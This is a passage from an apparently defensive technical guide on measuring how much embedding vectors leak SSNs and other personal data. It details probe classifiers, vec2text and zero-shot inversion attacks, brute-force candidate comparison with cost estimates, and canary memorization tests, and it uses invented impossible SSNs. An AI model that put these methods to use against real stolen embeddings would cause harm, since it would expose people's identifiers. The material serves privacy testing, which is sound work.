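| Area, group, serial | 3 | 10,996 | 0.11%, 1%, 0.01% |
| Area, group, two halves of the serial | 4 | 1,197 | 0.11%, then about 1% each |
| Single digits | 9 | 90 | about 10% each |

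With 100,000 training messages, a classifier for a single digit has about 10,000 examples of each digit value. A classifier for the area has about 110 examples of each value, and one for the full serial number has only ten, which is probably too few.

Research on the inner workings of language models also supports training a separate classifier for each digit. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) describes how researchers gave language models numbers up to 2,000, trained a small predictor for each digit on the models' internal vectors, and concluded that the models represent numbers digit by digit. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports recovering the value of a number from the vector of its single token with very high accuracy. Both results concern vectors before pooling, so they make it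 likely that the digits reach the last layers of an embedding model, but don't show how much is left once the model has pooled thirty tokens into one vector. Because tokenizers often group digits in threes, it would be sensible to try classifiers for groups of digits as well and keep whichever division works best on a third set of messages, used for neither training nor the final score.

Recovery also depends on the type of classifier. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), researchers used classifiers to read digits from a model's internal vectors while it worked on three-digit sums. Linear classifiers, which only weight and add the numbers in the vector, did poorly, while other types recovered the digits with high accuracy in the deeper layers. A small network with a hidden layer is a better starting point for an SSN test than a linear classifier, and it takes little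 more compute to train.

This approach is workable because the classifiers choose from short lists of answers. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) reports that earlier attacks, which used classifiers to predict the words of a sentence, recovered less than 3% of names and other named entities. An attack that generated text did far better on the same embeddings. A tester who wants to recover Pruitt's name as well as his SSN will need that kind of attack.

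### Turning digit predictions into a shortlist

Each classifier produces a probability for every value on its list, and the tester can use these to rank complete candidates. If $p_j(s_j \mid z)$ is the probability that classifier $j$ gives to part $s_j$, the score of a candidate $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_j \log p_j(s_j \mid z)$$

The attacker removes candidates that break the format rules, then ranks the rest by score. The top candidate is the first guess, and the top five form a shortlist. If a test uses impossible SSNs, the filter must follow the test batch's format rules, because the real SSN rules would remove every correct answer.

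If the classifiers read each digit with 90% accuracy and make independent mistakes, the first guess gets all nine digits right only 39% of the time and the last four right 66% of the time. To recover half of all numbers in full, the attack would need about 93% accuracy per digit. The shortlist makes up for some of these mistakes, because when a classifier gets a digit wrong, the correct digit is often its second choice.

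To check the test itself for mistakes, the tester shuffles the labels, so that each training vector is paired with another message's digits, and retrains the classifiers. Their accuracy on the test messages should fall to the baseline. If it doesn't, the numbers are not as random as they should be or the scoring has a bug.

An attacker who knows every word of a message except the number can recover it without a classifier by inserting each candidate number into the text, embedding the result and comparing it with the stored vector. If only the last four digits are missing, this takes at most 9,999 queries. The same text normally gives the same vector, or nearly the same, so the right candidate should stand out unless the system has rounded its vectors or added noise to them. This test is worth running on a few dozen messages before training any classifiers, because if the right candidate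 does not stand out even here, classifiers facing unknown wording will have little signal to use.

If the exhaustive search succeeds and the classifiers fail, the vector still contains the digits, so the classifiers' failure is not evidence of safety. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), on sensitive information in vectors exported from language models, warns that such results depend on the classifier's capacity and don't guarantee safety against a stronger attacker. The tester should try a larger network and several times as many training messages, and plot accuracy against the number of messages. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number tested, an attacker with more training messages would do better than the test.

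## Reconstructing whole texts that contain numbers from embeddings

A segment attack works only if the tester knows the format of the number and can imitate the wording around it. Someone who steals a backup of a support desk's vectors may not know the format or the wording. Most of the messages contain no SSN, and nothing distinguishes Dale Pruitt's vector from those of other people waiting for refunds. Embedding inversion suits this case because it produces a whole text, which the attacker can search for anything shaped like an SSN.

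The best-known inversion attack is vec2text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Pruitt's message is about that long, but the texts in the paper were ordinary prose, so it is much less clear that the attack would get his nine digits right.

### How vec2text works

With $f$ again for the embedding model and $z$ for the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text whose embedding is most similar to $z$:

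$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \cos\big(f(x), z\big)$$

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text makes a guess and improves it:

1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, turns $z$ into a first guess.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector, $\hat{z}$.
3. A second language model, the corrector, receives $z$, $\hat{z}$, the difference $z - \hat{z}$ and the words of the guess, and writes a revised text.
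4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the experiments.

The corrector takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so a small network first expands each of the three vectors into 16 token-sized ones. In one comparison, 50 rounds of correction reconstructed 52.0% of texts exactly with the re-embedding in step 2 and 4.2% without it.

The attacker can also keep several guesses at once and, after each round, retain those whose embeddings are closest to $z$. This is a form of beam search. Morris and colleagues report these exact-match rates for texts of the kind they had trained on:

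| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The headline figure therefore depends on short texts, a thorough search and GTR-base, an open model built for search. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the tests and got 94.0% in the first setting, only 4.8% in the middle one and 8.1% in the last. For the middle setting, they had to use the attack model for texts of up to 128 tokens, which does badly on short texts, because Morris and colleagues had never released the model they trained on 32-token texts. A tester who downloads the 128-token model and runs it on short support messages could report a leak rate more than ten times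 too low.

Morris and colleagues also attacked embeddings of hospital notes from the MIMIC-III database, cut to 32 tokens. Other researchers had replaced the removed patient names in these notes with fake ones. The attack recovered 89.2% of full names but only 26.0% of notes exactly, so a test that counted only exact matches would have missed most of the recovered names.

Some names were reconstructed with small errors, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". An attacker with a staff list or a phone book could probably correct these. Errors in an SSN are harder to correct, since nearly every other combination of digits is just as plausible.

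### Why digits are harder than words

Take two texts, $x_a$ and $x_b$, that differ in a single digit. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them given the vector are

$$\frac{P(x_a \mid z)}{P(x_b \mid z)} = \frac{P(z \mid x_a)}{P(z \mid x_b)} \times \frac{P(x_a)}{P(x_b)}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the vector, and the second is how likely each text was to begin with, which a language model learns from its training. The second factor helps a lot in choosing between words. After "my refund still hasn't", "come" is far more likely than "cone", so little evidence is needed from the vector. When two candidate texts differ only in a random digit, the second factor is about 1. All 29.7 bits of a random SSN therefore have to come from the vector, while the language model can fill in much of the sentence around it.

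A correctly recovered number may not have come from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes give an example sentence about a novel first published in London in 1847 by Smith, Elder & Co. Their attacks on three embedding models all recovered the correct year, though they changed the wording. But those details fit *Jane Eyre*, so the language model may have learned the year in training.

Morris and colleagues give a more encouraging example for an attacker, a Wikipedia sentence about a German painter. The first guess got his birth year wrong by 20 years. The second had the right year and month, but the day was a week off and the birthplace was wrong. The third had the full date right and was missing only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly. So repeated correction can fix wrong digits, at least in a date.

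The second and third guesses both had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target, but only one had the right date. An attacker therefore can't be sure that a number is right at a similarity of 0.99, but can be fairly confident at exactly 1, even without seeing the original. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out that pooling can in principle give different texts the same vector, but Morris and colleagues found no sign of this in their experiments. Those experiments did not look specifically at texts that differ by one digit, so a tester should check how far apart the embeddings of such texts are in the model being tested.

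### How a good similarity score can hide a wrong number

Suppose an attack on Pruitt's message produces this:

> Hi, my refund still hasn't come. Name is Dale Pruitt, social is 666-48-1857. Can someone look at this?

The text is perfect except that the 3 in 1357 has become an 8. A caller who gave a bank those last four digits would fail the check. The table scores this output, and another in which all nine digits are wrong, by several common measures:

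| Measure | 666-48-1857 | 000-91-2468 |
|---|---|---|
| Words right | 94% | 94% |
| BLEU | 84 | 84 |
| Characters right | 99% | 91% |
| Tokens of the SSN found | 83% | 33% |
| SSN recovered | no | no |

BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words the two texts share, on a scale of 0 to 100. When words are split at spaces, the SSN is one of the eighteen words, so word overlap and BLEU are the same whether one digit is wrong or all nine are. If digits are grouped in threes, as assumed in the token row, the second output scores one third because its two hyphens are correct.

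Elaasar and Lopes warn that BERTScore, which estimates how similar two texts are in meaning by using a language model to compare their words in context, doesn't measure the recovery of numbers. They reconstructed texts from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On general instructions, the average BERTScore was 95.1 out of 100, but only 24.5% of the reconstructions matched the originals exactly. On Wikipedia passages, the figures were 90.7 and 14.4%.

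The tester should therefore extract the number from the output and score it separately. The matching rule should ignore hyphens and spaces, because vec2text often gets dashes and brackets wrong even though they are common in its training data. An output with no SSN-shaped string counts as a failure. The tester can report the results by part and position, as for a segment attack.

### The closest evidence: passwords and personal details

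No published inversion test seems to score SSN-like digit strings in this way. The closest is an experiment by Seputis and Langerak on passwords from the 2015 breach of 000webhost, a web hosting company. They took 1,000 passwords at each of three strength levels, embedded each password separately and ran vec2text without extra training on passwords.

The attack exactly recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings. It recovered none exactly from GTR-base embeddings. Yet token F1 on easy passwords was almost the same for both models, at 36 for ada-002 and 37 for GTR-base. Token F1 measures how many tokens the output shares with the original, so a tester who looked only at that score would have judged the two models equally vulnerable. Seputis and Langerak left out BLEU because it is unreliable for such short strings.

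They suspect that the GTR attack failed because it had less training data. Text length is another possible cause, since Morris and colleagues trained that attack on passages cut to 32 tokens, while the easy passwords average 3.5 tokens. So the zero result may be due to a poor attack rather than a safe embedding.

With digits grouped in threes, a hyphenated SSN takes six tokens, between the averages of 4.6 for the medium passwords and 11.2 for the hard ones. Its recovery rate may still fall outside the 4% to 22% range for those passwords. An SSN in a message would be harder to recover because it has other text around it, which the passwords did not, and because many passwords contain names, words or years, which are easier for a language model to predict than random digits. But an attacker who trained on thousands of messages with invented SSNs should do better than one using an off-the-shelf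 attack. The experiment shows that vec2text can sometimes recover short strings with little meaning, including a few hard passwords, without special training.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence, but also reports how often vec2text recovers personal details in running text from unprotected GTR-base embeddings. On PII-Masking-300K, a public dataset with 27 types of personal information, vec2text recovered 86% of the words for a person's sex, 84% of countries, 75% of states and 68% of cities. The paper gives no separate rates for SSNs, phone numbers or birth dates.

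These four types have few possible values, and a blind guess at someone's sex is right about half the time. Tsai and colleagues count the share of sensitive tokens that appear anywhere in the reconstructed text. This measure is reasonable for a country but misleading for an SSN, as the token row in the table above shows. They also tested clinical notes, where age, the only type usually written as a number, had the lowest rate at 58%, compared with 70% for diseases, 83% for symptoms and 88% for sex. That fits the idea that numbers are harder to recover, though results for two-digit ages are weak evidence about nine random digits.

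On a set of short general sentences, vec2text recovered 60% of the sensitive tokens. Of two older attacks, a simple classifier that predicts which words are present recovered 53%, and an attack that generates the text in one pass recovered 25%. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* introduced the one-pass attack and had found it far better than classifiers at recovering names. The ranking evidently depends on the data and on how well each attack is trained, so it is worth running both the classifiers and an inversion attack on the same vectors.

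### Comparing candidates with the stolen vector

An attacker with a list of possible values can skip the reconstruction. In a candidate comparison, the attacker embeds each value $v$ on the list $C$ and picks the one closest to the stolen vector:

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{v \in C} \cos\big(f(v), z\big)$$

The attacker embeds each value by itself, so the attack requires no training data or knowledge of the surrounding words. Zhu and colleagues used this method to identify 74.2% of birth dates in Wikipedia biographies.

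The indirect version of the attack, which compares the dates with a reconstructed sentence, is meant for embedding services that refuse very short inputs. It can use any embedding model for the comparison, but the same attack succeeded 58.1% of the time with BGE-Large-en and 75.6% with E5-Large-v2. A tester who tried only BGE-Large-en would have missed a sizeable part of the leak.

Neither rate shows how often the reconstructed sentences contained the right date. Zhu and colleagues chose not to search the sentences for the date because they expected errors. A reconstructed date that is a week off can still lead to the right answer if no other candidate is close. Their biography set has only 1,480 sentences, so if they took the candidates from it, there were at most about 1,480 candidate dates, compared with 36,525 dates in a century. A tester can avoid this doubt by using every date in the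 range as a candidate.

Elaasar and Lopes processed about 370 texts a second while training their attack on OpenAI's model. At that rate, embedding every date in a century would take less than two minutes, and embedding all 889 million valid SSNs would take about four weeks. The SSNs would cost about $530 to embed at the 2023 rate that Morris and colleagues quote, $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens. Neither the time nor the price would stop a determined attacker, who could reuse the results for every stolen vector from the same model.

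The bigger obstacle is picking the right SSN out of so many. If the similarity scores of the wrong candidates follow a bell curve, the highest would be about four standard deviations above the average among 36,525 dates, and about six among 889 million SSNs. The true value has to score higher than that. An SSN embedded by itself also probably gives a weaker signal than a date, because embedding models learn what dates mean from ordinary text but would represent most SSNs as little more than "some nine-digit number". Zhu and colleagues' lower success rate with blood pressure readings is consistent with this, although those readings were also in longer texts.

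Candidate comparison is more useful for SSNs when only a few digits are in doubt. If an inversion attack produces a number with one wrong digit, there are only 9 × 9 = 81 possible corrections, and with two wrong digits there are 2,916. The tester can run the exhaustive search from the previous section on these alternatives, using the reconstructed message in place of the known wording. This works only if the rest of the message is nearly right, because a wrong word elsewhere may move the vector more than a wrong digit does. But the search takes little compute and is worth running before counting a near miss as a failure.

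### Attacks that need little or no training

Vec2text needs a separate attack model trained for each embedding model. Morris and colleagues trained theirs on millions of passages, which took up to two days on four graphics processors. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 62 hours on five graphics processors to train one for text-embedding-3-small. Newer methods avoid most of this training.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes ZSinvert, an attack that works on any embedding model the attacker can query. An ordinary language model writes a text one token at a time. At each step, the attack keeps 30 partial texts, takes the 30 most likely next tokens for each, embeds all 900 extended texts and keeps the 30 closest to the stolen vector. It then repeats the search, asking the language model for sentences similar to the best one so far. A correction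 model, which takes ten minutes to train and then works for every embedding model, revises the resulting text. Reconstructing one passage takes about 90 seconds.

The output is less accurate than vec2text's, with token F1 between 50 and 60 for four embedding models, compared with 99 for vec2text in its best setting. Zhang and colleagues argue that a thief doesn't need the exact words, and report that more than 80% of reconstructed Enron emails leaked information. They asked GPT-4 whether each reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original, so an email with the right topic and a wrong phone number could count as a leak. The 80% figure is evidence that confidential subjects leak, but it can't be used to estimate how often digits do.

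ZSinvert can also miss numbers because of how it builds text. If the attacker's language model groups digits in threes, about a thousand tokens could follow "social is", and the right one is no more likely than the others. A list of 30 candidates would include it only about 3% of the time. If the model uses one token per digit, all ten digits fit on the list. The same attack on the same vector could therefore succeed or fail depending on the attacker's tokenizer. A tester should choose a language model that splits numbers into single digits, or the test may fail for a reason unrelated to the embedding.

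Other methods still rely on leaked samples but need far fewer. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million, whereas its own attack works with a few. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte explain in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) that the attacker trains a text generator on vectors from their own embedding model, then fits a linear formula that converts the victim's vectors into the form that model produces. *LAGO* (2025) extends the idea to attacks across languages, using similarities between the languages. Zero2Text, a 2026 method that Raelijohn and colleagues also describe, needs no leaked samples. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them with the victim's model and uses the results to update the conversion formula.

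These methods let more attackers invert embeddings, but they may be poor at recovering digits. A conversion formula fitted to a few samples can capture a message's topic but blur the small shifts that distinguish one SSN from another. If such an attack finds no SSNs, the tester should still train a full vec2text attack. Its training set should include the messages made for the segment attack, because the web passages researchers normally use were not chosen to contain SSNs.

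## Which embedding models give up the most

Published attacks do not give a reliable ranking of embedding models. The widest comparison on a fixed-format string covers eight language models from 2018 and 2019, and the share of birth dates an attacker recovers varies eightfold among them. The same models rank differently under other attacks, and nobody seems to have published the same test for the models companies use now.

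### Eight older models and a birth date

Pan and colleagues ran their segment attack, with one classifier each for the year, month and day in a Chinese citizen ID, on all eight models:

| Model | Developer | Vector length | Whole birth date right | Equivalent accuracy per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | Google | 1,024 | 48.8% | 79% |
| GPT | OpenAI | 768 | 28.1% | 65% |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 768 | 25.9% | 64% |
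| BERT | Google | 1,024 | 21.9% | 60% |
| XLM | Facebook | 1,024 | 18.7% | 57% |
| ERNIE 2.0 | Baidu | 768 | 15.2% | 53% |
| XLNet | Google | 768 | 11.2% | 48% |
| RoBERTa | Facebook | 768 | 6.1% | 39% |

The vector lengths come from the follow-up study, *Evaluating Privacy Risks of Deep Learning Based General-Purpose Language Models*, which covers these eight models and five more. The last column is the cube root of the whole-date rate, which is the accuracy each classifier would need if the year, month and day were equally hard to read. In practice the three differ a little, as they did for Transformer-XL.

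The eightfold gap between the top and bottom of the table comes from only a roughly twofold gap on each part, because the three accuracies multiply. With the nine digits of an SSN, a small difference per digit would grow even more. Two models' vectors may therefore hold fairly similar amounts of information even when one model is reported to leak eight times as much as the other.

The attack recovered 6.1% of birth dates from RoBERTa's embeddings, the lowest rate among the eight models. That is still more than 2,000 times better than blind guessing, which succeeds about once in 37,000 tries. Someone who stole 10,000 of these embeddings would get about 610 correct birth dates, and the classifiers' probabilities would help to pick out which guesses to trust.

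Some adjacent models in the table have scores too close to rank. GPT and GPT-2 differ by 2.2 percentage points, which could easily be sampling error even if Pan and colleagues had used all 1,000 of their IDs for testing. The gaps at the two ends of the table, below Transformer-XL and above RoBERTa, are probably too large to be sampling error.

### Does the tokenizer explain RoBERTa's low score?

Pan and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's byte-level tokenizer protects it. Such a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from bytes, the units in which computers store text, rather than characters. But GPT-2 also has a byte-level tokenizer, and the attack recovered four times as many birth dates from GPT-2's vectors as from RoBERTa's. RoBERTa reuses GPT-2's vocabulary, so apart from special markers the two models should split an ID into the same tokens.

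The byte-level design also makes no difference for digits. Each digit is one byte, so a tokenizer that starts from bytes and one that starts from characters begin with the same pieces. The design matters for accented letters, Chinese characters and emoji, which take several bytes each. For digits, the groups that the tokenizer merges can matter. Differences in merging might help to explain the gap between BERT and GPT-2, for example, but not a gap between two models with the same vocabulary.

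There are at least three other candidates. All are hypotheses, and no published experiment seems to have tested them on ID numbers.

The explanation that best fits the table is that training shaped the pooled vector in some models and not in others. Transformer-XL, GPT and GPT-2, which take the top three places, were all trained to predict the next token from the ones before it. The vector at the last position can draw on the whole string, and training favors keeping whatever helps predict what follows, which may well include recent digits. RoBERTa was trained to fill in hidden tokens, a task that relies on the vectors at the hidden positions. BERT was trained on this task too, but also on predicting whether two passages belonged together from the vector of a special marker. RoBERTa's developers dropped that second task, so nothing in RoBERTa's training required any one vector to represent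 the whole text.

If the order were random, three given models would have a 1 in 56 chance of taking the top three places. That is suggestive, but searching eight results for a pattern is likely to turn one up by chance. XLNet also fits the idea poorly, because it too was trained to predict tokens, though in shuffled order, and it came seventh.

Vector length is another possible explanation, because a longer vector has more room for detail. The three models with 1,024-number vectors average 29.8%, and the five with 768 average 17.3%. Most of that difference is due to Transformer-XL, though. Without it, the longer vectors average 20.3%, and both GPT models exceed that with only 768 numbers.

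The classifiers may instead have trained badly on RoBERTa's vectors. Vectors from different models differ in scale, and a small network with fixed settings can learn well from one model's vectors and poorly from another's. In that case, RoBERTa's vectors might hold as much information about the date as GPT-2's, and a more careful attacker would find it.

A tester could distinguish these explanations in an afternoon, since training the classifiers for one model takes under half an hour on a PC. GPT-2 and RoBERTa are the natural pair to compare because they share a vocabulary and a vector length. If averaging the token vectors closes the gap between them, the original choice of vector caused it, and if rescaling the vectors before training closes it, the attack caused it.

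RoBERTa's score is no reason to trust a modern search model built on it. Developers usually train the pooled vectors of such models directly, pulling the vectors of matching texts together and pushing others apart. This training could preserve or remove information about digits, depending on whether the matching texts shared numbers.

### The order changes with the attack

Pan and colleagues also ran keyword tests, in which a classifier decides from the vector whether the text contains a given word. Transformer-XL, which leaked birth dates the most, was among the models that leaked the least in one setting of that test. In another setting, RoBERTa was near the top for leakage, although it had leaked birth dates the least.

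The follow-up study replaced the separate classifiers with a single network that scores how likely any given word is to be in the text behind a vector. It trained the network on 50,000 short treatment descriptions from US government medical records and tested it on 10,000 more. For each test vector, the network ranked a list of 100 common medical words. With vectors from GPT-2, GPT-2-Large, XLNet and XLM, at least 60% of the top five words were in the text, and those five included at least 60% of the listed words in the text. The top 20 included about 90% of them. Picking 20 words from the list at random would include 20% on average, though always picking the most common ones would do better.

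XLNet is in the group that leaks medical words the most, but it ranks second from bottom for leaking birth dates. Transformer-XL is not in the leakiest group. One possible reason is that words can be related in meaning, unlike random digits. For a text that mentioned radiation and a CT scan, one of the wrong guesses from XLNet's vector was "X-ray". A vector that captures the topic well gives an attacker most of the medical vocabulary, but knowing the topic doesn't help them guess an SSN's serial number.

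A third attack in the follow-up study infers the number of tokens in a text. On texts of 10 to 20 tokens, it was right more than 97% of the time for most of the English models, but only a little over 70% of the time for Transformer-XL. Always guessing the most common length would have been right 23.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that Transformer-XL reveals less about length because it encodes only the distances between tokens, while BERT and similar models encode each token's absolute position. Even if this design makes length harder to infer, it did not protect birth dates.

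The attack did worse against Chinese models on the length test, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. For Baidu's ERNIE, it was right 37.8% of the time, compared with 24.0% for always guessing the most common length. The researchers attributed the weaker results on Chinese models to the complexity of the language, which has a larger vocabulary and less certain word boundaries. But they had only 2,094 Chinese texts to train on, compared with 48,224 English ones. A classifier trained on so few examples might have done badly on the English models too.

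The same reversal appears with vec2text. Morris and colleagues recovered short passages of ordinary prose far more often from GTR-base than from OpenAI's ada-002, but Seputis and colleagues recovered whole passwords only from ada-002. Which model looks safer therefore depends on the result, and neither result has much to do with SSNs. Part of the reversal must also be due to the attack models, because Morris and colleagues trained the one for each embedding model on a different collection of text.

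### Newer commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes compared two commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base as the older reference point. They trained a vec2text attack for each and tried it on 800 texts of each of five kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long. These are the shares of texts that they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and spaces at the ends:

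| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

OpenAI's model leaked the most in every row and GTR-base the least. However, Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of numbers, and they say their results are not a general ranking. They tried one kind of attack, with one training run per model.

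The gaps also shrink as the text becomes harder to predict. The attack recovered 3.2 times as many health-related instructions from OpenAI's model as from GTR-base, but only 1.6 times as many code snippets. Many of the health questions may follow stock forms such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model can complete from a few clues. In code, one wrong bracket spoils an exact match, and in that respect code is probably closer to an SSN. With 800 snippets, the difference between 7.0% and 6.0% is within sampling error, and so is the difference between Mistral's model and GTR-base on Wikipedia passages.

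The ranking of the models can depend on which score is used. On paraphrased instructions, Mistral's model leaks more than GTR-base by exact match (12.6% against 8.1%) but less by BLEU (13.8 against 24.4). On code, it has the highest BLEU of the three models and the lowest BERTScore. SSN extraction should be scored only on the digits.

The three attacks were not trained quite equally either. Elaasar and Lopes report one set of training settings for all three, but the numbers of updates they list for the first-guess network are consistent with two passes over the same 8.75 million passages in batches of 512 for GTR-base, 384 for Mistral's model and 128 for OpenAI's. An update adjusts the network's parameters after one batch of examples, so smaller batches mean more updates. The first-guess network got 34,194 updates for GTR-base, 45,592 for Mistral's model and 136,772 for OpenAI's, and the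 three models rank in the same order by leak rate. Training was more even for the network that makes the corrections, which got between 68,386 and 91,010 updates, with the most for Mistral's model.

Vector length also increases in the same order, from 768 to 1,024 to 1,536 numbers. Three models are too few to tell whether the longer vectors, the extra updates or something else about OpenAI's model made the difference. The effect of vector length would be easy to check because OpenAI lets customers ask for shorter vectors from text-embedding-3-small. A tester could embed the same messages at 1,536 and at 768 numbers and train an attack on each. Elaasar and Lopes suggest this kind of experiment but did not run it.

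### Google and Qwen models

No published test appears to compare Google's current embedding models with others on the recovery of text or numbers. Elaasar and Lopes wrote code to attack Google's gemini-embedding-001 but could not get the access they needed to run it. The only Google model in their study is GTR-base, which is several years old.

The evidence is a little better for embedding models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open language models. Zhang and colleagues tested one, gte-Qwen, with ZSinvert, the attack that needs almost no training. From the vector of an Enron email congratulating someone on a promotion to managing director, the attack produced a garbled text that still mentioned congratulations, a promotion and "MD". The embeddings of the reconstructed emails had a similarity of about 0.89 to those of the originals. The reconstruction in the German painter example scored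 0.99 even with the wrong birth date, so 0.89 is far too low to expect correct digits. The result shows that this model's embeddings leak the subject of an email, but not whether they leak SSNs.

Deng and colleagues tested how well 13 embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B and text-embedding-3-small, handle numbers in a search. They wrote a thousand questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. A model was correct if the right answer's vector was closer to the question's vector than the wrong answer's was. The models averaged 54% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

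| Numbers in the question and answers | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | NV-Embed-v2 | text-embedding-3-small | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 62.5% | 62.0% | 50.8% | 55.9% |
| Two digits | 55.1% | 55.1% | 54.0% | 52.5% |
| Three digits | 53.9% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.6% |
| Four digits | 52.3% | 49.1% | 50.6% | 50.0% |

On four-digit numbers, none of the 13 models did measurably better than guessing, which would usually score between about 47% and 53% on a thousand questions. The embeddings could still contain enough about long numbers to leak an SSN, because the test only measures whether a model places 20% nearer than 5% to a question about "over 15%", which requires the vector to reflect which number is larger. An attacker only needs the vector to change in some consistent way when a digit changes, since a classifier can learn that pattern even if it has nothing to do with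 size.

For example, text-embedding-3-small scored 52.7% on the original set of questions, with numbers from 1 to 999, which is barely above guessing. Yet a linear formula could probably read the rough size of the number from its vectors, if the earlier reading of Deng and colleagues' regression scores is right. Models built on large language models scored 56% on the search task, compared with 51% for older models, but it is unknown whether they also leak more digits.

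### A fair comparison

Since no published ranking covers SSNs, a team choosing between models has to make its own. The steps are much the same as in the test of a single model, but everything except the embedding model has to stay fixed:

1. Generate the numbers once, in the two batches of impossible SSNs described earlier, and use the same ones for every model.
2. Put them into the same carrier sentences, meaning the invented messages that surround each number. Vary the position of the number, include versions with and without hyphens, and add a set in which the number stands alone.
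3. Embed everything with the settings that the real system would use, and write down the model version, the vector length, the pooling method and any task setting.
4. Train the same attacks on each model's vectors, with the same training messages, the same number of updates and the same number of attempts at tuning.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the starting values that determine a network's initial parameters and the order of its examples.
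6. Score every digit, every part and the whole string, as first guess and among the first five, and set each result beside its guessing baseline.

The task setting in step 3 matters because some services produce different vectors for the same text depending on whether the customer intends to search, sort or compare. Elaasar and Lopes's code for Google's model, for instance, requests 768-number "semantic similarity" vectors. Results from those vectors might not apply to a company that stores search vectors of another length.

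In step 4, the tester should equalise training by the number of messages and updates rather than by hours, and should rescale each model's vectors in the same way before training. Elaasar and Lopes needed about 4 hours to train the first-guess network for GTR-base, which ran on their own machines, and 13 hours for OpenAI's model, which they queried over the internet, although both networks seem to have been trained on the same amount of text. An equal time limit would have favoured the local model's attacker for reasons unrelated to the vectors.

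Comparing models by inversion attack also requires the same search effort for each model. Elaasar and Lopes used up to five rounds of correction and kept one guess at a time, while Morris and colleagues got their best results with 50 rounds and several guesses at a time. Seputis and colleagues found that more rounds and more guesses at a time both help, and they recommend adding rounds first when time is limited.

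Running several kinds of attack on every model shows whether the models rank the same under each attack. Tsai and colleagues tested their defence this way, using three attacks on each of three embedding models. They also made pairs of sentences that were identical except that one lacked the sensitive words. Such pairs would make a good control here, because any SSN that an inversion attack produces from a message without one is made up, and the tester can measure how often this happens with each model.

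Repeating an inversion attack with several random seeds takes far more computing time than repeating a classifier. Elaasar and Lopes estimate that their three attacks took 773 hours of graphics-processor time in total, so five seeds would take nearly 3,900. A sensible compromise is to run the classifiers with at least five seeds on every model and train an inversion attack only for the one or two models the team is seriously considering. If the results for one model vary more between seeds than the averages vary between models, the comparison does not show a difference between the models.

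The number of test messages also limits how small a difference between models a test can detect. If an attack recovers the last four digits from about 20% of messages, two models tested on 1,000 messages each must differ by about 3.5 percentage points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. With 10,000 messages each, about 1.1 points is enough. When an attack recovers no complete number from 10,000 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is about 300 times the blind success rate for the batch that starts with 666.

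Both kinds of score in step 6 are necessary because each can mislead when used alone. In the 666 batch, six digits vary. If the errors are independent, a model that gives up each digit with 80% accuracy yields all six for about 26% of messages, and one with 90% accuracy yields them for 53%. The per-digit scores make these models look almost equal, even though the second yields complete numbers about twice as often. When accuracy is low, the whole-string scores can hide a difference between models. Models with 20% and 40% accuracy per digit both yield complete numbers for less than half a percent of messages, but the second is much closer to leaking the last four digits to an attacker with a better classifier.

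## Planting invented numbers to measure memorization

The embedding tests worked because the tester had invented the numbers and so knew the right answers. Testers can measure memorization in a language model the same way, by planting random strings called canaries in its training data.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the canary test, which has five steps:

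1. Choose a format with gaps in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Fill the gaps with random values.
3. Add the finished sentences to the training data, some of them once and others many times.
4. Train the model with exactly the settings planned for the real one.
5. Score each canary against all the other values that its format allows.

Most of their experiments used a network that predicts text one character at a time. It had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. That is tiny by today's standards, but the scoring works the same way for a model of any size.

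### From log-perplexity to exposure

Log-perplexity measures, in bits, how improbable a string is according to the model:

$$\mathrm{Px}(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 \Pr(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

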